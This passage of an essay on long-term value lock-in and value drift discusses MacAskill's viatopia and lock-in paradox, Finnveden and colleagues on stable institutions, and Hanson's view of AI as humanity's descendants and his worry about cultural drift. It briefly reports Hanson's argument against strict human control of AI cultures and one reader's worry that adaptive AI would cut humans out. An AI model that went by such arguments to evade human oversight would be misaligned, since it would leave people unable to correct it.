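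The floor may be much too low, since lives worth living would continue even if locusts owned every star but one. In an illustration with numbers close to his own views, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and, if it does, achieves only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. A floor that guaranteed only survival would secure just the 2%.

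A higher floor starts to resemble a full list of values. If it guaranteed that half of all resources went to good lives, somebody would have to define a good life and apply the definition to minds that its authors had never imagined. If they wrongly believed that some kind of mind could not be conscious, the floor would not protect it. MacAskill also warns that a world's commitment to a few minimal moral norms might lead, step by step, to a much more thorough lock-in.

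### A procedure for changing one's mind

Finnveden and colleagues think a good institution would plausibly resist all changes except a few kinds that people endorse, such as those made through democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill describes a similar state he calls "viatopia", a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that is. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views flourish, many futures remain possible, and people reflect carefully before making major decisions. Another essay in the series, *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests delaying widespread space settlement to keep options open.

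A fixed procedure for changing values forbids changes that arrive by coup, manipulation or sheer numbers. It also has to forbid people from abolishing the procedure, even when most of them want to, because otherwise a single bad vote could end all later votes.

Different careful procedures for reflecting on values could lead to different results. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that people who reflect must decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and simple theories, and how far they are willing to move from where they began. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions willing to do ambitious philosophy might eventually behave in much the same way. In that case, the details of the procedure would matter little, and only institutions that refused to do some of the philosophy could remain different.

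People might also reject what their reflection recommends. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many would see a wiser version of themselves as an undesirable alien, and they imagine trying to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. In an interview published by Stanford CIS, Hugo Mercier cites experiments in which people who start with a wrong intuition rarely reason their way out of it, because they mostly look for arguments for what they already believe. This would probably be less of a problem if opponents had to argue with each other than if people reflected privately.

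Somebody also has to protect the procedure. Hanson's review of MacAskill's book quotes MacAskill's "lock-in paradox", which holds that we must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill would accept limits on competition between countries for this purpose. Hanson answers that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits could itself freeze values, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under that power than under competition. The danger is serious because protecting the procedure would require many of the powers of inspection and control that make enforcement so threatening to freedom.

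### Nothing at all

A civilization could also fix none of its values and let each generation choose its own. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be happy to give AI systems some control of the future even if they do not share his exact values, as he would be with human children.

Hanson defends this view at greater length in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that culture now does most of what genes once did, and that people are training AI systems to express and value love, laughter, art, law and liberty. In his view, AI systems that pass these on are our descendants, and natural selection favours instincts to support descendants, however strange those descendants are. He compares fearing AI to banning people from leaving Earth because space settlers might eventually outnumber those who stayed. Before anyone leaves, the settlers could be anyone's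 descendants, so nobody has a rival to guard against.

Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, argues that our descendants would have differed from us even without AI. He reasons that human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of the economy, which will probably speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. A single decade might then bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. In a passage quoted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "simply fear of change". *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* treats this charge as a serious warning against trying to control too much.

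If Hanson is right that human values would drift very far anyway, someone who cares where they end up has to worry about that drift as well as AI. One of Hanson's readers also objects that he gives too little attention to the possibility of everyone dying. And the claim that AI systems are our descendants depends on their continuing to pass on love and art, which selection among them might not allow.

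The best argument for fixing some values in place is that values may settle even if nobody intends it. MacAskill thinks AI could remove the main causes of changes in values, such as death and rivalry, and he compares history to a roulette wheel that spins unpredictably but always stops. He expects this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He argues that lasting effects are likely but doesn't argue that they would be good.

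Finnveden and colleagues argue more simply that a society with some constant chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would more likely than not happen within 7,000 years. A civilization that had fixed none of its values would then get whatever values a dictator had chosen, or whatever outcome competition happened to produce, which is the kind of unchosen future Assadi describes.

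These arguments depend on society being easier to shape now than it will be later. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical post about MacAskill's book, calls that claim contentious. If it is wrong, a civilization has less reason to hurry and can correct more of its mistakes later. According to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in, and would push for open-minded values only if some lock-in were coming anyway.

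### Hanson's later worry

By 2024, Hanson had become worried about today's rapid changes in cultural norms. Lifeboat Foundation's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) reproduces his complaint that reason does not drive most of them.

Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops* argues that customs can now drift a long way from what keeps a society going. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often destroyed those whose customs worked badly, and neighbours replaced them. Now one elite culture dominates the world, it changes fast, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson thinks falling fertility is the most plausible example of this drift, and he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline. Groups like the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, would then take over within a few centuries. At that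 rate, a million people would become about 33 billion in 300 years.

This partly fits his earlier view, because he judges change by whether it leaves descendants, so he can welcome very strange descendants and still dread having none. But he had also argued that descendants should be free to choose what they become, and people who choose small families and more leisure are using that freedom. He answers that lineages with such habits disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to survive. This is a good reason to avoid dying out, but it does not show that the surviving values will be worth having.

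The two views conflict more over which values would last. The Quillette essay includes democracy in what AI systems will inherit from us. *Our Big Oops* lists democracy, leisure and travel among the habits that may have spread only because selection has weakened. If so, stronger selection might correct the drift by removing part of the inheritance that was supposed to make AI systems our descendants.

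Hanson hopes that AI will bring stronger selection. Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* suggests that poverty and war could weed out the cultures of digital minds living on subsistence wages, as they once weeded out human cultures. He thinks strict human control would prevent this selection and prolong cultural drift. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes people will let capitalism shape AI cultures, without shielding AI systems from the market or forcing them to follow human culture. One reader asks why anybody would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, since the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out.

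The subsistence wages that Hanson offers as a cure for cultural drift could also drive out art and affection. His explanation of drift is more useful, because it implies that ending competition would not keep values safe either. A singleton that allowed only one culture would have little variety or selection, the conditions he blames for drift, so it would need some other way to notice when its customs had stopped working.

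### Telling growth from erosion

People could judge whether a change in values was progress by how it came about, instead of by whether they like the result, as they usually do. A change looks like growth if it happened for reasons that the earlier agents could accept, and like erosion if it happened only because the agents who held the new values multiplied. In a passage that Hanson quotes in his review, MacAskill says that faster economic growth or higher fertility does not make a society morally superior, and that views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy.

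The Price equation partly separates these causes. Suppose 80 of 100 minds care about friendship and leave one copy each, while the other 20 leave an average of 1.5 copies each. Suppose also that a tenth of the copies of the friendly minds are persuaded to stop caring. The friendly share falls from 80% to about 65%, with unequal copying and persuasion each accounting for half of the fall. But minds can also change by accident or under pressure, so the half that comes from changed minds counts as growth only if the reasons for the change were good enough for the earlier minds to accept.

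Some good changes would fail the test. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that altruistic people may save more and have more children because they care about the future. Their values could then spread without anyone being persuaded. But when a change fails the test, nobody has checked whether it is an improvement, and its spread is not evidence that it is.

Competition can also shape the reasons agents accept for changing their values. If minds that found leisure childish worked harder and made more copies of themselves, nearly everyone would eventually agree that leisure was childish. So the earlier agents, whose standards that competition has not yet altered, have to judge the change. A civilization that stored old minds could ask them. But they would need protection from arguments that had been practiced on spare copies of them, and opponents of the change would need an equal chance to reply.

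Earlier agents may also reject good reasons for a change, and some past moral changes would have been hard to explain to them. In Lantz's paraphrase of another conversation, Zvi expects that an average ancient Greek would, on reflection, endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson lists changes that many ancient people would have hated, such as abandoning their gods, talking back to authority and caring more about romance than family duty. If Hanson is right, a strict test of whether earlier agents would accept a change would have blocked much of what people now call progress.

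Hanson also thinks argument is a weak cause of changes in values, because people mostly go along with the world around them. A test that required argument to be the cause would reject nearly every change in history. A looser test could require only that the earlier agents would accept the reasons if they heard them, but, as with safety pacts, it would also accept clever excuses.

Many changes in values spread through both persuasion and competition. Liberal ideas persuaded people, and liberal societies also grew richer and outcompeted most others. Bostrom's tax on faster-growing minds could help show how far such an idea would have spread if its carriers had not grown any faster than others. If the tax had kept everyone in the example growing at the same rate, persuasion alone would have cut the friendly share to 72%. Even that figure could include some effects of competition, because people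 tend to copy the rich. They would keep adopting a value that had once made its holders wealthy after the tax had taken away those holders' lead.
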